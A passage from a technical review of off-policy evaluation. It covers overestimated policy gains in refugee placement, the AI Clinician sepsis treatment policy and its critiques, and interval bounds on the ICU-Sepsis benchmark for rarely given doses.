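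E[ Q̂(X, π(X)) − Q*(X, π(X)) ]

Splitting the data removes errors caused by chance in one sample, but not errors that both models make. The catalogue researchers could rely on separate records because their estimates were plain averages over many observations of both actions, so they had little error other than chance to correct.

In Bastani and colleagues' first example, the model is too simple. The benefit of a dose between 0 and 1 rises in a straight line to 100 at a dose of 0.99, then falls to 0 at a dose of 1. The records contain unlimited data on randomly chosen doses, and the researcher fits a straight line through the origin. The line is almost exactly right for 99% of doses, and its typical error (the root mean square) is under 6 points. But it predicts the greatest benefit, 99.5, at a dose of 1, where the true benefit is 0. The error occurs despite the line's overall accuracy and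 the random choice of doses, and splitting the data would not remove it because a second sample would give the same line.

A sudden drop like this is unusual for a single dose. But with many patient characteristics and treatments, a model can be wrong about many rare combinations without much effect on its average accuracy, and the optimisation searches all of them. Assigning treatments at random protects against confounding, but it does not make the model accurate for those combinations.

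The third defence is to use a more flexible model, which could represent the drop. Flexible models need regularisation, a penalty or other restriction that stops them from fitting noise. The second example shows how regularisation can create a false gain. There are two locations, A and B, and almost all past refugees went to B. In either location, a refugee's outcome is bx, where x is a personal characteristic with an average of 0 and b is a positive number. The model has one coefficient for x and an extra one that applies only in B, so it can represent the truth exactly with coefficients of b and 0.

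Because nearly everyone in the records lived in B, the data can be used to estimate the sum of the two coefficients but hardly either one separately. Ridge regression, a common form of regularisation, penalises the sum of the squared coefficients. Splitting b equally gives a penalty of b²/2, whereas the true coefficients give b², so both estimates end up close to b/2. The resulting predictions are accurate in B but not in A. With b = 10, a refugee with x = −1 has a predicted outcome of −10 in B and −5 in A, although the true outcome is −10 in both. The policy therefore sends everyone with a negative x to A, for an average predicted gain of about 0.2b that does not exist.

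All four defences apply to this example. The model is accurate on past data because hardly anyone went to A, and new samples lead to the same split. Bastani and colleagues prove that if placements in A become rarer as the sample grows, the error on past data can approach zero while the false gain remains. If the share of placements in A stayed fixed, enough data would correct the model. The examples prove that the defences can fail, but not how often.

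### Model-free estimates from the real placements

The original refugee-matching researchers replied in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) with estimates that depend less on a model. They used inverse probability weighting, a form of importance sampling that counts only the refugees whose actual placement matched the new assignment and gives more weight to those whose placement was unlikely. They also used an augmented version, which starts from the model's predictions and corrects them with the outcomes of the matching refugees. Both methods assume that past placements were close to random, which the researchers confirmed with the agency.

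The table shows estimated gains in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The actual employment rate was about 34%. "Pooled" means the researchers merged the smallest locations into one group, and placement within that group is random.

| Data | Model-based | Inverse probability weighting | Augmented weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 2018 assignments | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
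| The same, pooled | 12.5 | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) |
| 2016 arrivals, new models | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| The same, pooled | 7.8 | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) |

Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the original results. The estimates are all positive, and the model-based figures are not consistently the highest, so some real gain seems likely. But the intervals are too wide to determine how large it is. Across all their variations, 6 of 30 intervals extend below zero, and the 30 are not independent because they reuse the same placements.

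Model-free evaluation is this imprecise because few past placements match the ones a new policy recommends. If 43 locations were equally large and past placement was random, only about 23 of every 1,000 refugees would have gone to the recommended location. Pooling small locations helps, but the policy can then no longer match people to particular ones.

A randomised trial would test the gain more directly. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes one in Switzerland, where about half of the asylum seekers in the pilot receive a recommendation from the matching tool, GeoMatch. Placement officers decide whether to follow it, so the trial measures the effect of giving recommendations. The Global Compact on Refugees' *GeoMatch* reports over 1,000 families since 2020 and says that the outcomes, employment after three years, were not yet ready to analyse.

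### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is Bayesian. Before looking at the estimates, the decision-maker states a prior, which is a probability distribution for the true values. Combining it with an estimate gives a posterior mean, the average true value in light of both. If the prior is normal with mean μ₀ and standard deviation τ, and the estimate V has a normal error with standard deviation σ, the posterior mean is

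w·V + (1 − w)·μ₀, where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Shrinkage moves noisier estimates further towards the prior mean, which can change which option is chosen. Suppose the prior mean is μ₀ = 0 and the prior standard deviation is τ = 1. An estimate of 2 with standard error σ = 2 shrinks to 0.4, while an estimate of 1 with σ = 0.5 shrinks only to 0.8, so the second option becomes the better choice.

If the prior is right, choosing the option with the highest posterior mean causes no disappointment on average, because the posterior mean already takes account of the data that guided the choice. Ben-Haim objects that the right prior is hard to find. In the example of three worthless options, a prior with τ = 1 would halve every estimate and reduce the average disappointment from 0.85 to about 0.42. Only a prior that put all the true values at zero would remove it. But a prior that is too sceptical can hide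 a real improvement.

Bansak and colleagues suggest that shrinkage may explain why their model-based estimates were not too high. Their newer models are Bayesian, and boosted trees also tend to pull predictions towards the average. If the models understate how much some refugees benefit from particular locations, the true gain could exceed the estimate. But shrinkage protects against false gains only if it pulls the estimates towards no difference between the options. In the ridge example, regularisation created a false gain because it shrank both coefficients and so invented a difference between the locations. A penalty on the location-specific coefficient alone would have moved it towards zero, its true value.

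### Choosing a policy whose gain can be shown

Shrinkage and model-free evaluation can correct an inflated forecast, but a policy with a large expected gain may still be impossible to confirm. In an earlier paper, *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) account for the later test when they search for a policy. They hold back the treatments and outcomes of a test group and look for policies with both a high expected improvement over current practice and a high expected z-score, which is the estimated improvement in the test group divided by its standard error.

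The policy with the highest expected z-score stays close to current practice. It changes treatment probabilities most for people with a large predicted benefit and predictable outcomes, and only slightly for people whose outcomes vary a lot. Increasing the expected improvement beyond this point lowers the expected z-score. Choosing this policy therefore means accepting a smaller expected gain so that the gain can be shown, and some people who would probably benefit from a change continue to receive roughly the current treatment.

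The method also requires test data in which every person had some chance of receiving each treatment, and those probabilities must be known. A trial can provide such data, but ordinary hospital records usually cannot. The method includes a formula for the highest expected z-score any policy can reach on a given test group, so researchers can work out beforehand whether their data could confirm an improvement.

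## Sepsis treatment: the AI Clinician and its re-examinations

In sepsis treatment, errors can build up over a sequence of decisions, as with the catalogues, and the search for the best policy tends to pick one whose estimated value is too high by chance, as with refugee placement. The best-known attempt to learn a treatment policy for sepsis is the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, reported that its policy was reliably better than the clinicians' own. Other researchers soon questioned how the team had prepared the data and evaluated the policy.

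### From hospital records to doses

The researchers built the AI Clinician using records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital, taken from the public database MIMIC-III. They tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other intensive-care units across the United States.

The AI Clinician study used up to 72 hours of data from around the start of each patient's sepsis, divided into four-hour steps. Each step had 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and earlier illnesses. A clustering program grouped similar steps into 750 states. The 25 actions were dose combinations like those in ICU-Sepsis, a later, cleaned-up version of this model. For each drug, the lowest level meant no dose, and each of the other four covered a quarter of the doses clinicians had given. The reward at the end of the stay was 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100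 if the patient had died. The discount factor was 0.99. The second database did not record 90-day survival, so the study used survival to hospital discharge for those patients.

Komorowski and colleagues estimated the transition probabilities by counting transitions in 80% of the Boston admissions. They left out transitions seen fewer than five times, so that the policy could choose only among treatments that clinicians gave fairly often. They then used policy iteration, which starts with a random policy and calculates its value in every state. It then switches to the action with the highest action value in each state, and repeats both steps until the policy stops changing. On a given model, policy iteration and value iteration find the same best policy value.

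The Boston stays averaged 14.4 steps, so the 13,666 training admissions contained about 197,000 steps. That averages about 260 steps per state, but only about 10 per state-action pair.

The finished policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the clinicians gave. Patients in the second database received vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have raised this to 30%.

### Importance sampling

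For the off-policy evaluation, the researchers used importance sampling, the method behind the inverse probability weighting in the refugee case, extended to sequences. If clinicians gave the policy's dose to one patient in four, each of those patients counts four times and so stands in for the three who got something else. Over several steps, these factors multiply. The weight of patient n is

wₙ = Π π_e(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ)

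where the product runs over all the steps of the stay. π_e is the policy under evaluation, π_b is the behaviour policy, and aₜ and sₜ are the recorded action and state at step t. With Rₙ for the patient's total reward and N for the number of patients, the estimated value is

V̂ = (1/N) · Σ wₙRₙ

This estimate is unbiased if the clinicians' probabilities are known, if the clinicians sometimes chose each action the policy might take, and if the states contain everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. But it can be extremely noisy. If the policy always picks a single action in each state, π_e is 1 for that action and 0 for the rest, so a patient's weight drops to zero if the clinician chose a different action even once.

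Suppose clinicians choose the policy's action half the time, independently at each step, and all stays have the same length. The table shows how many of 10,000 patients would receive the policy's action at every step.

| Steps in the stay | Share matching throughout | Expected matches in 10,000 | Weight of each match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 625 | 16 |
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 39 | 256 |
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 0.3 | 32,768 |
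| 18 | 1 in 262,144 | 0.04 | 262,144 |

With 15 steps, there is a 74% chance that no patient matches, in which case the estimate is zero. If one patient matches and survives, the estimate is 32,768 × 100 / 10,000, or about 328, even though the scale only goes up to 100.

Weighted importance sampling avoids such impossible values by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

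V̂_w = Σ wₙRₙ / Σ wₙ

The estimate always lies within the range of observed rewards. It is biased in small samples, but the bias disappears as the number of patients grows. If only one patient matches, the estimate is that patient's outcome, 100 or −100.

The effective sample size measures how many patients the estimate really rests on. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, use the standard formula:

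ESS = (Σ wₙ)² / Σ wₙ²

If all N weights are equal, the effective sample size is N. If 100 patients have a weight of 1 and one patient has a weight of 100, it is 200²/10,100, or about 4. The 101 patients provide about as much information as four equally weighted ones.

Komorowski and colleagues softened their policy for the evaluation, so that it took its preferred action 99% of the time and split the remaining 1% among the other 24 actions. This keeps every patient's weight above exactly zero. In the 15-step example, however, patients whose treatment matched the policy's preferred action at every step would still carry 0.99¹⁵, or 86%, of the total weight on average. When the records contain no such patient, the few who match most closely carry most of the weight.

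### An estimate with almost no deaths

In the second database, the clinicians' policy had an estimated value of 56.9 and the AI Clinician's had 84.5. These values are easier to judge as death rates. A patient certain to survive a stay of average length has a value of about 87, because the reward comes at the end and is discounted by 1% per step. On that scale, 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of about 17%, close to the 16.4% of patients who died in hospital, and 84.5 corresponds to less than 2%. Even without discounting, 84.5 would mean a mortality of about 8%, half the actual rate. Komorowski and colleagues noted that 10 to 15 years of attempts to reduce sepsis mortality with new treatments had all failed, so a gain this large should have looked suspicious.

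The estimate for the Boston validation patients was higher still. Komorowski's doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning Approaches to Optimise the Management of Patients with Sepsis* (2019), gives it as 87.7, about what it would be if nobody died. Part of the excess may be the optimizer's curse, because the researchers built 500 models from different groupings of the data and kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound on the validation patients. Testing the chosen policy in the second database removes this effect, but not a bias in the estimator itself.

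The confidence bounds came from bootstrapping. If a few survivors have most of the weight, they also have it in most of the resampled datasets, which is enough to make the estimates agree. The 2018 paper acknowledges that the intervals could be biased. It also reports that when the researchers kept the policy fixed and estimated the clinicians' behaviour from 500 different groupings of patients, the policy's lower bound was above the clinicians' upper bound in only 66.4% of cases.

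To support the transition model, the researchers later simulated 2.5 million stays under the clinicians' policy and found a mortality of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. This is a weak test, because the model was built from stays under that same policy. Komorowski warns in his thesis that a model can perfectly reproduce the performance of the policy that generated its data and still represent reality very poorly.

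### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

Five months before the AI Clinician appeared, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) warned about this kind of evaluation in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. The co-authors included Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, three of the AI Clinician's developers. The group learned sepsis policies from a similar set of 19,275 patients, also with 750 states and 25 actions, and randomly split the data into training and test sets 50 times.

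Of the 3,855 patients in a test set, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero. Gottesman and colleagues call this count the effective sample size, though the formula above gives the same number or a lower one. An estimate from so few patients would be noisy even if they were typical, and these patients were not. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients, because a shorter stay gives clinicians fewer chances to depart from the policy.

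The unweighted estimates were wrong by many orders of magnitude. The weighted estimates were possible values, but they varied too much for the researchers to rank the policies with confidence. The learned policy appeared better than the clinicians' under one method that also used a model of the outcomes, but this possible advantage disappeared under a method without such a model.

Estimates from the transition model alone varied much less but were far too high. The estimate for the learned policy was about 70, but with this study's discount factor of 0.95, a value of about 50 would mean that every patient survived a stay of average length.

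More records would reduce the noise in importance sampling, but the number required can be unrealistic. In the 15-step example, it would take 3.3 million patients to find 100 who match at every step.

### Why giving no drugs looked best

In one of the comparisons by Gottesman and colleagues, the policy with the highest estimated value was never to give fluid or vasopressors. In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out a similar oddity in the 2018 AI Clinician paper's own results, where a policy of giving no drugs outperformed the clinicians in most of the 500 models.

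A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose half of 200 patients are severe cases, and doctors leave 90% of mild cases untreated but only 1% of severe ones. Without treatment, 95% of mild cases and 20% of severe cases survive, so treating nobody would give 57.5% survival. On average, the records contain 90 untreated mild cases, each with a weight of 1.11, and one untreated severe case with a weight of 100. The records have a 37% chance of containing no untreated severe case, and the weighted estimate is then about 95%. If they contain exactly one, that patient makes up about half of the total weight.

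With 20,000 patients instead of 200, the data would include about 100 untreated severe cases and the estimate would be close to the truth, so part of the problem is a lack of data. But if doctors never leave a severe case untreated, the data have no coverage of that choice, and the estimate stays at 95% however many records there are. And if the states do not distinguish severe from mild cases, the estimate settles at about 94%, the survival rate among all untreated patients, because of confounding, which more records do not correct either.

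Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied to Jeter and colleagues within weeks, in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agreed that the estimate for the no-drug policy covered only the healthiest patients. They argued that the same bias did not affect the AI Clinician, because a policy biased towards healthy patients would mostly have recommended no drugs, whereas theirs recommended more vasopressor than the clinicians gave. This does not settle the matter, because the recommendations came from policy iteration on the transition model, and they used importance sampling only to evaluate and select the finished policies. A policy can recommend plenty of drugs and still have a value estimate that is based on a few patients with short stays and good outcomes.

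Jeter and colleagues suggest that the weighting taught the AI Clinician to avoid treating very sick patients so that it would not be penalised for their deaths. However, the weighting was not used to learn each model's policy, although it could have favoured policies that avoided treating these patients when the developers chose among the 500.

Jeter and colleagues also re-created the method with 5,366 patients who had received both drugs, using one-hour steps. They showed one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while the learned policy gave no treatment. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model with different patients, and that a single case proves little. They added that excluding patients who did not receive both drugs removes one of the hardest decisions, whether to start a drug at all. These objections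 are fair, and the re-creation is weaker evidence about the AI Clinician than the no-drug result.

The reply also described the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. As evidence of caution, it reported that more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched the policy's choice in 513 of the 750 states. But 5% is about 13 observations in an average state, and the share was 5% or less in the other 237 states.

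### Different policies from the same records

Gottesman and colleagues tested whether small changes in the method would alter the policy much, which should not happen if the records determined the best treatment. They grouped the patients into 100 states, learned a policy, and repeated the procedure four times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The new policies agreed with the first on an average of 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement with the first policy fell to 14%.

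Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, made a broader comparison using data from 7,956 patients and a neural-network version of Q-learning. They changed one design choice at a time and counted how often each policy recommended each dose. Using four-hour instead of one-hour time steps led to 40% more vasopressor recommendations. Policies recommended high fluid doses more often when the reward was based on the patient's condition at the end of the stay and later survival than when it was based on the immediate change in prognosis. Results also differed between two common types of network for summarising a patient's history, and the researchers knew of no medical or statistical reason to prefer either.

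Repeated training runs with different random starting weights for the network produced policies that used vasopressors quite differently but had similar estimated values, so the estimates gave no basis for choosing among them. More records would help to separate policies whose true values differ, but training a neural network repeatedly can still produce different policies with any amount of data.

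Across these settings, some recommendations looked harmful. Two of the learned policies were 5 to 7 times as likely as physicians to give vasopressors to patients with low organ-failure scores, but they rarely gave the sickest patients the high doses that physicians commonly used. Gottesman and colleagues had seen the same undertreatment. Lu and colleagues suspect that the policies extrapolated to treatments that are rare in such patients, or that the states did not fully capture how ill the patients were.

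### Errors that more records would not correct

Some of the faults came from how researchers had set up the problem, and no amount of extra data would remove them. One is leaving past treatment out of the state. Lu and colleagues found that a policy learned without it recommended vasopressors at every step for every patient. Too much fluid can build up in the lungs, and vasopressors can damage the heart and blood vessels, so doctors hold back when a patient has already received a lot. Such patients also tend to do worse. If the state omits earlier doses, further treatment looks better than it is, because the patients who receive it are often those who have had little so far. The three earlier neural-network studies of sepsis that Lu and colleagues reviewed had all left out treatment history. The records contain this history, so adding it to the state is enough to fix the problem.

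The set of available actions can have a similar effect. When Gottesman and colleagues let a learner decide only whether to put a patient on a breathing tube, it chose the tube much more often than clinicians did. It had identified the patients who needed more care, but the tube was the only treatment it could choose. The excess disappeared when the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to the options.

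The second piece of evidence for the AI Clinician is also flawed. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones, and the plot of mortality against the difference between the two doses was U-shaped, with its lowest point near zero. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plot for a policy that picks doses at random and for one that never treats, and both plots were also U-shaped. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so mortality rises with the dose whatever the policy recommends. Most recommended doses were also tiny compared with the largest ones, so nearly every policy looked like the no-treatment policy on the plot. Data from more patients would smooth the curve without fixing these problems.

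In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues conceded another weakness of their plot. It averaged each patient's differences from the recommended dose, so a patient who received a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little counted as a perfect match.

### What four-hour steps hide

Jeter and colleagues objected to the four-hour steps because vasopressors act almost at once. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover with the drug within one step. The summary of that step may then show normal pressure together with a vasopressor, and an algorithm could learn that patients with normal pressure need the drug. Komorowski and colleagues called four hours "quite coarse" and a compromise between the amount of data available and the ability to follow rapid changes.

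Lu and colleagues note that with infinite data, shorter time steps would be better, since each state would describe the patient closer to the moment of the decision, but with limited data, the extra flexibility can make the policy unstable. Shorter steps also make importance sampling harder, because each stay has more of them. If clinicians have a 50% chance of matching a policy over one four-hour step, they would need an 84% chance at each one-hour step to match it as often over four hours.

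Sun and Tang compared time steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on the same group of patients. Patients receive more fluid over a longer step, so Sun and Tang scaled the fluid levels to the step length. They also converted actions between step lengths so that they could evaluate each policy on data prepared with the other steps. The learning method allowed only actions that clinicians were reasonably likely to take, and the effect of step length depended on how they estimated that likelihood. With a fixed estimate based on similar patients, steps of one and two hours gave the best and most stable results overall. The comparison relied on weighted importance sampling with past records, so it shows only which policies had the best estimated results. None of the policies has been tried on patients.

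Timing errors can also arise within a step. If a program summarises measurements and treatments over the same four hours, it can treat a measurement taken after a treatment as part of the state that led to that treatment. The usual remedy is to pair each treatment with measurements from the preceding step. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, show that this creates the opposite error. When a nurse measures high blood sugar and raises the insulin dose within the same step, the measurement that prompted the change appears to be its result. In intensive-care records of insulin infusions, this error affected more than 70% of the measurement and dose-change pairs that fell within the same step, and it was more common with wider steps.

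Frost and colleagues then measured the consequences in a simulator of type 1 diabetes that American regulators accept in place of animal studies. They made the time between decisions vary at random and generated records with a competent control program. They then applied three learning methods to either the original records or versions converted to regular steps of ten minutes, two hours or four hours. The simulator allowed them to test every resulting policy.

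With the original timing, the two methods that optimise the policy clearly outperformed the program that had produced the records. With four-hour steps, all three methods, even the one that only imitates recorded actions, did worse than that program, and performance was up to 60% lower than with the original timing. A shortage of entries does not explain this, because the ten-minute version had more entries than the original and its policies also did worse.

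The usual check failed to reveal the problem. Frost and colleagues estimated each policy's value with fitted Q-evaluation, which works like fitted Q-iteration but follows a fixed policy instead of taking the maximum. On the two-hour and four-hour data, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved, while on the original data its predictions were reasonably accurate. The regular steps had distorted the learning and evaluation records in the same way, so the two were consistent.

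The simulator is simpler than a hospital, and real doctors do not time their decisions at random, so the size of the loss may differ for sepsis. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026 and found that 43 used data converted to regular time steps and 45 evaluated their policies only on past records. They recommend keeping the original times and using methods that allow for varying intervals.

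### Guidelines for evaluation

Based on their experiments, Gottesman and colleagues recommended in 2018 that researchers work with clinicians to check that the records contain whatever guided past treatment, since no statistical test can confirm this. They also recommended reporting the effective sample size and examining where and why a policy departs from current practice. Above all, they advised researchers to consider only treatments that clinicians have used and policies similar to the clinicians' own, because past records can help identify the best of existing practice but not a better treatment that nobody has tried. An overlapping group that included Komorowski published guidelines in *Nature Medicine* in January 2019.

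Even a policy that closely resembles current practice can match few patients' full course of treatment. Gottesman and colleagues also evaluated a policy that always takes the clinicians' most common action in each state. No policy with one fixed action per state can be closer to current practice, yet only 167 of the 3,855 test patients received the treatment it recommends at every step. They therefore suggest policies that allow several treatments in each state and leave the final choice to the clinician.

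The gain in effective sample size can be large. Suppose again that clinicians choose a certain action half the time at each of 15 steps, and that a new policy chooses it 60% of the time instead of always, choosing the other actions proportionally less often. The effective sample size for 10,000 patients is then about 5,500. However, the possible improvement is smaller, because the new policy still gives most patients much the same treatment as before.

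## A sepsis benchmark: what records cannot say about rarely given treatments

The AI Clinician's value remained in doubt because so few patients had received the treatment it recommended. The ICU-Sepsis benchmark avoids this difficulty by replacing the patients with a model, a fixed table of transition probabilities. A computer can therefore calculate any policy's survival rate in the model exactly. The benchmark also gives researchers a common problem to work on. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position* that researchers set up treatment problems in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much a learned policy improves on ordinary care.

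An exact calculation requires an entry for every dose in every state, and hospital records do not supply them all.

### Filling in 15,587 missing rows

Choudhary and colleagues estimated transition probabilities only for the 2,238 state-action pairs that occur more than 20 times in the records, an average of about three of the 25 doses per state. Alif and colleagues call these pairs supported. The other 15,587 pairs have no usable estimate, but the benchmark still has to define transitions for them because much reinforcement learning software requires every action to be available in every state.

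By default, it uses the mean rule, under which an unsupported dose has the average effect of the supported doses in that state:

p(s′ | s, a) = (1/m) · Σ P̂(s′ | s, a′)

The sum runs over the m supported doses a′. If a state has three supported doses, leading to 90%, 80% and 70% survival, every unsupported dose leads to their average, 80%. The software package also offers a terminate rule, under which any unsupported dose kills the patient.

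A policy that picks one of the 25 doses at random has a survival rate of 0.780 under the mean rule and 0.008 under the terminate rule. The clinicians' policy goes from 0.782 to 0.416. Only 12% of the clinicians' decisions in the model are unsupported, but nearly half of the stays include at least one.

Random dosing seems to match the clinicians because the mean rule makes choosing at random from all 25 doses the same as choosing at random from the few that clinicians often use in a given state. The benchmark can therefore simulate only treatment that is fairly reasonable, as Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge.

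The finished table has no information about how much harm rarely used doses could do, which is easy to overlook when using it. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applied model checking, which computes exact probabilities for a given model, to ICU-Sepsis. Survival ranged from 63.3% under the worst possible policy to 87.5% under the best, and the paper presents these figures as hard bounds for any policy. But 63.3% is the worst result possible only among policies that use common doses.

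### The case for the mean rule

Choudhary and colleagues regard unsupported doses as unavailable and would prefer learners not to consider them. The package lists the permitted doses, and the mean rule is for software that cannot use this list. They reject making unsupported doses lead to death, which they consider artificial. A learner's score would rise quickly at first just because it had learned to avoid the fatal doses, and this could hide the differences between algorithms that the benchmark is meant to measure.

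They also considered making each unsupported dose a copy of one supported dose. But a learner would not be told that the two were identical, so the choice of which dose to copy could affect how fast it learned. Averaging avoids that choice and leaves the best possible survival rate unchanged.

This is a good argument for a benchmark that compares how quickly algorithms learn by interacting with a simulated hospital, which is the purpose of ICU-Sepsis. The argument is weaker when researchers use the benchmark to rank finished policies or test learners that avoid rare actions. Under the mean rule, a policy that gives rare doses scores the same as one that replaces each of them with a random common dose, so researchers cannot use the benchmark to detect harm from rare doses. They also cannot detect a loss from avoiding these doses, because under either rule some policy that uses only common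 doses scores at least as well as any other.

### An interval instead of a single value

The records do not show which rule is closer to the truth, so Alif and colleagues use the supported entries to calculate a policy's possible values under every way of filling in the rest.

Under the terminate rule, a policy's value J_term is the probability that a patient survives without ever receiving an unsupported dose. Any other way of filling in the table can only add survivors, so J_term is a lower bound and requires no assumption about the rare doses. Let p_π be the probability that policy π gives a patient at least one unsupported dose. This probability is the same however the table is filled in, since everything up to the first such dose depends only on supported entries. If all of these patients survived, the value would be J_term + p_π. The true value J therefore satisfies

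J_term ≤ J ≤ J_term + p_π

A lower upper limit requires an assumption that Alif and colleagues call "no hidden benefit". It means that giving a rare dose once, and then continuing with the policy, is no better for the patient than giving a random common dose and then continuing. This would be true, for example, if rare treatments worked like the usual ones but carried some extra risk of death. The bracketing theorem states that, under this assumption,

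J_term ≤ J ≤ J_mean

where J_mean is the value under the mean rule. The proof uses an exact relative of the simulation lemma. The difference in a policy's value between two versions of the table is a sum over the unsupported pairs. Each term multiplies how often the policy uses the pair by how much the pair's effect on survival differs between the versions. If no rare dose is better than the average common one, none of the terms can push the true value above J_mean. Every value in the interval is possible, because the extra risk of death could be anything from zero to 100%.

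Doctors often have good reasons for avoiding a treatment, so the assumption is plausible for many rare doses. But it excludes any rare dose that is better than the average common dose, even if it is worse than the best one. In the example with survival rates of 90%, 80% and 70%, a rare dose with 85% survival would violate the assumption even though a better dose is already in common use. The assumption may therefore rule out the benefit that researchers are looking for when they hope to find that doctors give some treatment too rarely.

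Alif and colleagues call a comparison between policies A and B certified when A's lower bound is above B's upper bound. A is then better even if its rare doses are as harmful as possible and B's are as good as possible. Only B's bound needs the no-hidden-benefit assumption. The test can miss real differences because it bounds each policy separately. If both policies give the same rare doses in the same states, the test still counts those doses as fatal under A and harmless under B, which cannot both be true.

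### A comparison that depends on one percentage point

The table gives survival rates in percent for five of the policies Alif and colleagues evaluated on ICU-Sepsis. BCQ is a learning method designed to avoid rare actions. The masked version can choose only supported doses, while the unmasked version can choose any.

| Policy | Lower bound | Upper bound with no hidden benefit | Upper bound without the assumption | Patients given a rare dose |
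|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy with supported doses only | 87.51 | 87.51 | 87.51 | 0 |
| BCQ, masked | 80.34 | 80.34 | 80.34 | 0 |
| BCQ, unmasked | 70.50 | 80.15 | 83.82 | 13.3 |
| Clinicians | 41.58 | 78.18 | 89.20 | 47.6 |
| Random | 0.84 | 78.01 | 99.73 | 98.9 |

Masked BCQ never gives a rare dose, so its lower bound equals its value, 80.34. If rare doses have no hidden benefit, unmasked BCQ's upper bound is 80.15, so masked BCQ is certified better. Without that assumption, unmasked BCQ's upper bound is 83.82, and the bounds don't show which policy is better.

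The certified result is fragile. Unmasked BCQ gives a rare dose to 13.3% of patients, and the mean rule implies that about 72.5% of them survive. If 74% survived instead, the two policies would be about equal. The 0.19-point gap between them is also only about one standard deviation across training runs.

Without the assumption, the best policy with supported doses, at 87.51, still beats unmasked BCQ, but it is not certified to beat the clinicians because their upper bound is 89.20.

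Most comparisons on ICU-Sepsis are less clear than the one between the best policy and unmasked BCQ. Alif and colleagues ran 20 learning methods on 50 simulated datasets, which gave 50 policies per dataset. Of the comparisons in which at least one policy could give an unsupported dose, only 6.6% were certified without the assumption and 46.3% with it. Half of the results that needed the assumption would fail if rare doses had just 9% of the largest possible hidden benefit. Of all pairs, 72.9% were certified, but most of these compared two policies that never give rare doses, so the filled-in entries did not affect them.

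### Tests where the truth is known

Nobody knows the true effects of the unsupported doses in ICU-Sepsis, so Alif and colleagues tested their method on simulators. One was a 2019 sepsis simulator by Oberst and Sontag with 606 states and 8 treatment combinations. Alif and colleagues used it to simulate 2,000 or 10,000 hospital stays, built a benchmark from those stays in the same way as ICU-Sepsis, and compared the benchmark's rankings with the true ones.

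With the exact transition probabilities for supported actions, none of the 152,237 certified comparisons was wrong. Of these, 110,330 did not need the assumption and were guaranteed mathematically to be correct, so only the other 41,907 test it. The lack of errors among them suggests that the assumption suits this simulator, where the simulated doctors usually choose the best treatment and rarely given treatments are mostly harmful. There were also no errors in a version where doctors rarely gave vasopressors even though these drugs could help.

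The researchers also used randomly generated decision problems. In those where they made rare actions better than common ones, 2,342 of the 3,459 certified comparisons that needed the assumption were wrong.

A real benchmark has to estimate the supported entries too. With estimated entries, 10.6% of certified comparisons were wrong on the sepsis simulator and 9.2% on the random problems. Most of the sepsis simulator errors came from comparing two policies that never take unsupported actions. Such policies have zero-width intervals because the intervals cover only uncertainty from unsupported actions. Sampling error in the supported actions can still make their estimated values wrong.

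In one setting with 2,000 stays, five learning methods had 89 certified wins over a sixth, and all 89 were wrong. On a scale from −1 for death to 1 for discharge, the five scored 0.444 to 0.453 on the benchmark and the sixth scored 0.440. Their true values were 0.364 to 0.422 for the five and 0.431 for the sixth. The optimizer's curse is a likely cause.

The intervals can include sampling error, but far fewer comparisons can then be certified. On the sepsis simulator, confidence limits with a 95% guarantee covered 94% of the possible range and certified no comparisons. Resampling the hospital stays, which has no such guarantee, reduced the share of wrong results from 11.0% to 2.4% across seven settings, but also reduced the share of comparisons it could certify from 80.2% to 49.6%.

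Grouping patients into states can do even more damage. When Alif and colleagues removed diabetes from the state description, 43.7% of certified comparisons were wrong, compared with 7.5% when it was included. ICU-Sepsis compresses 47 measurements into 713 states, and we can't count the errors this causes without a known ground truth.

### What a clinician can learn from the lower bound

Clinicians would have good reason to reject 41.6% as an estimate of their own results, since 77% of patients in the actual records survived. The terminate rule treats every rare dose as fatal, and 47.6% of patients in the model receive at least one, so no more than 52.4% could survive. The rule is therefore far too harsh for the clinicians' own use of rare doses.

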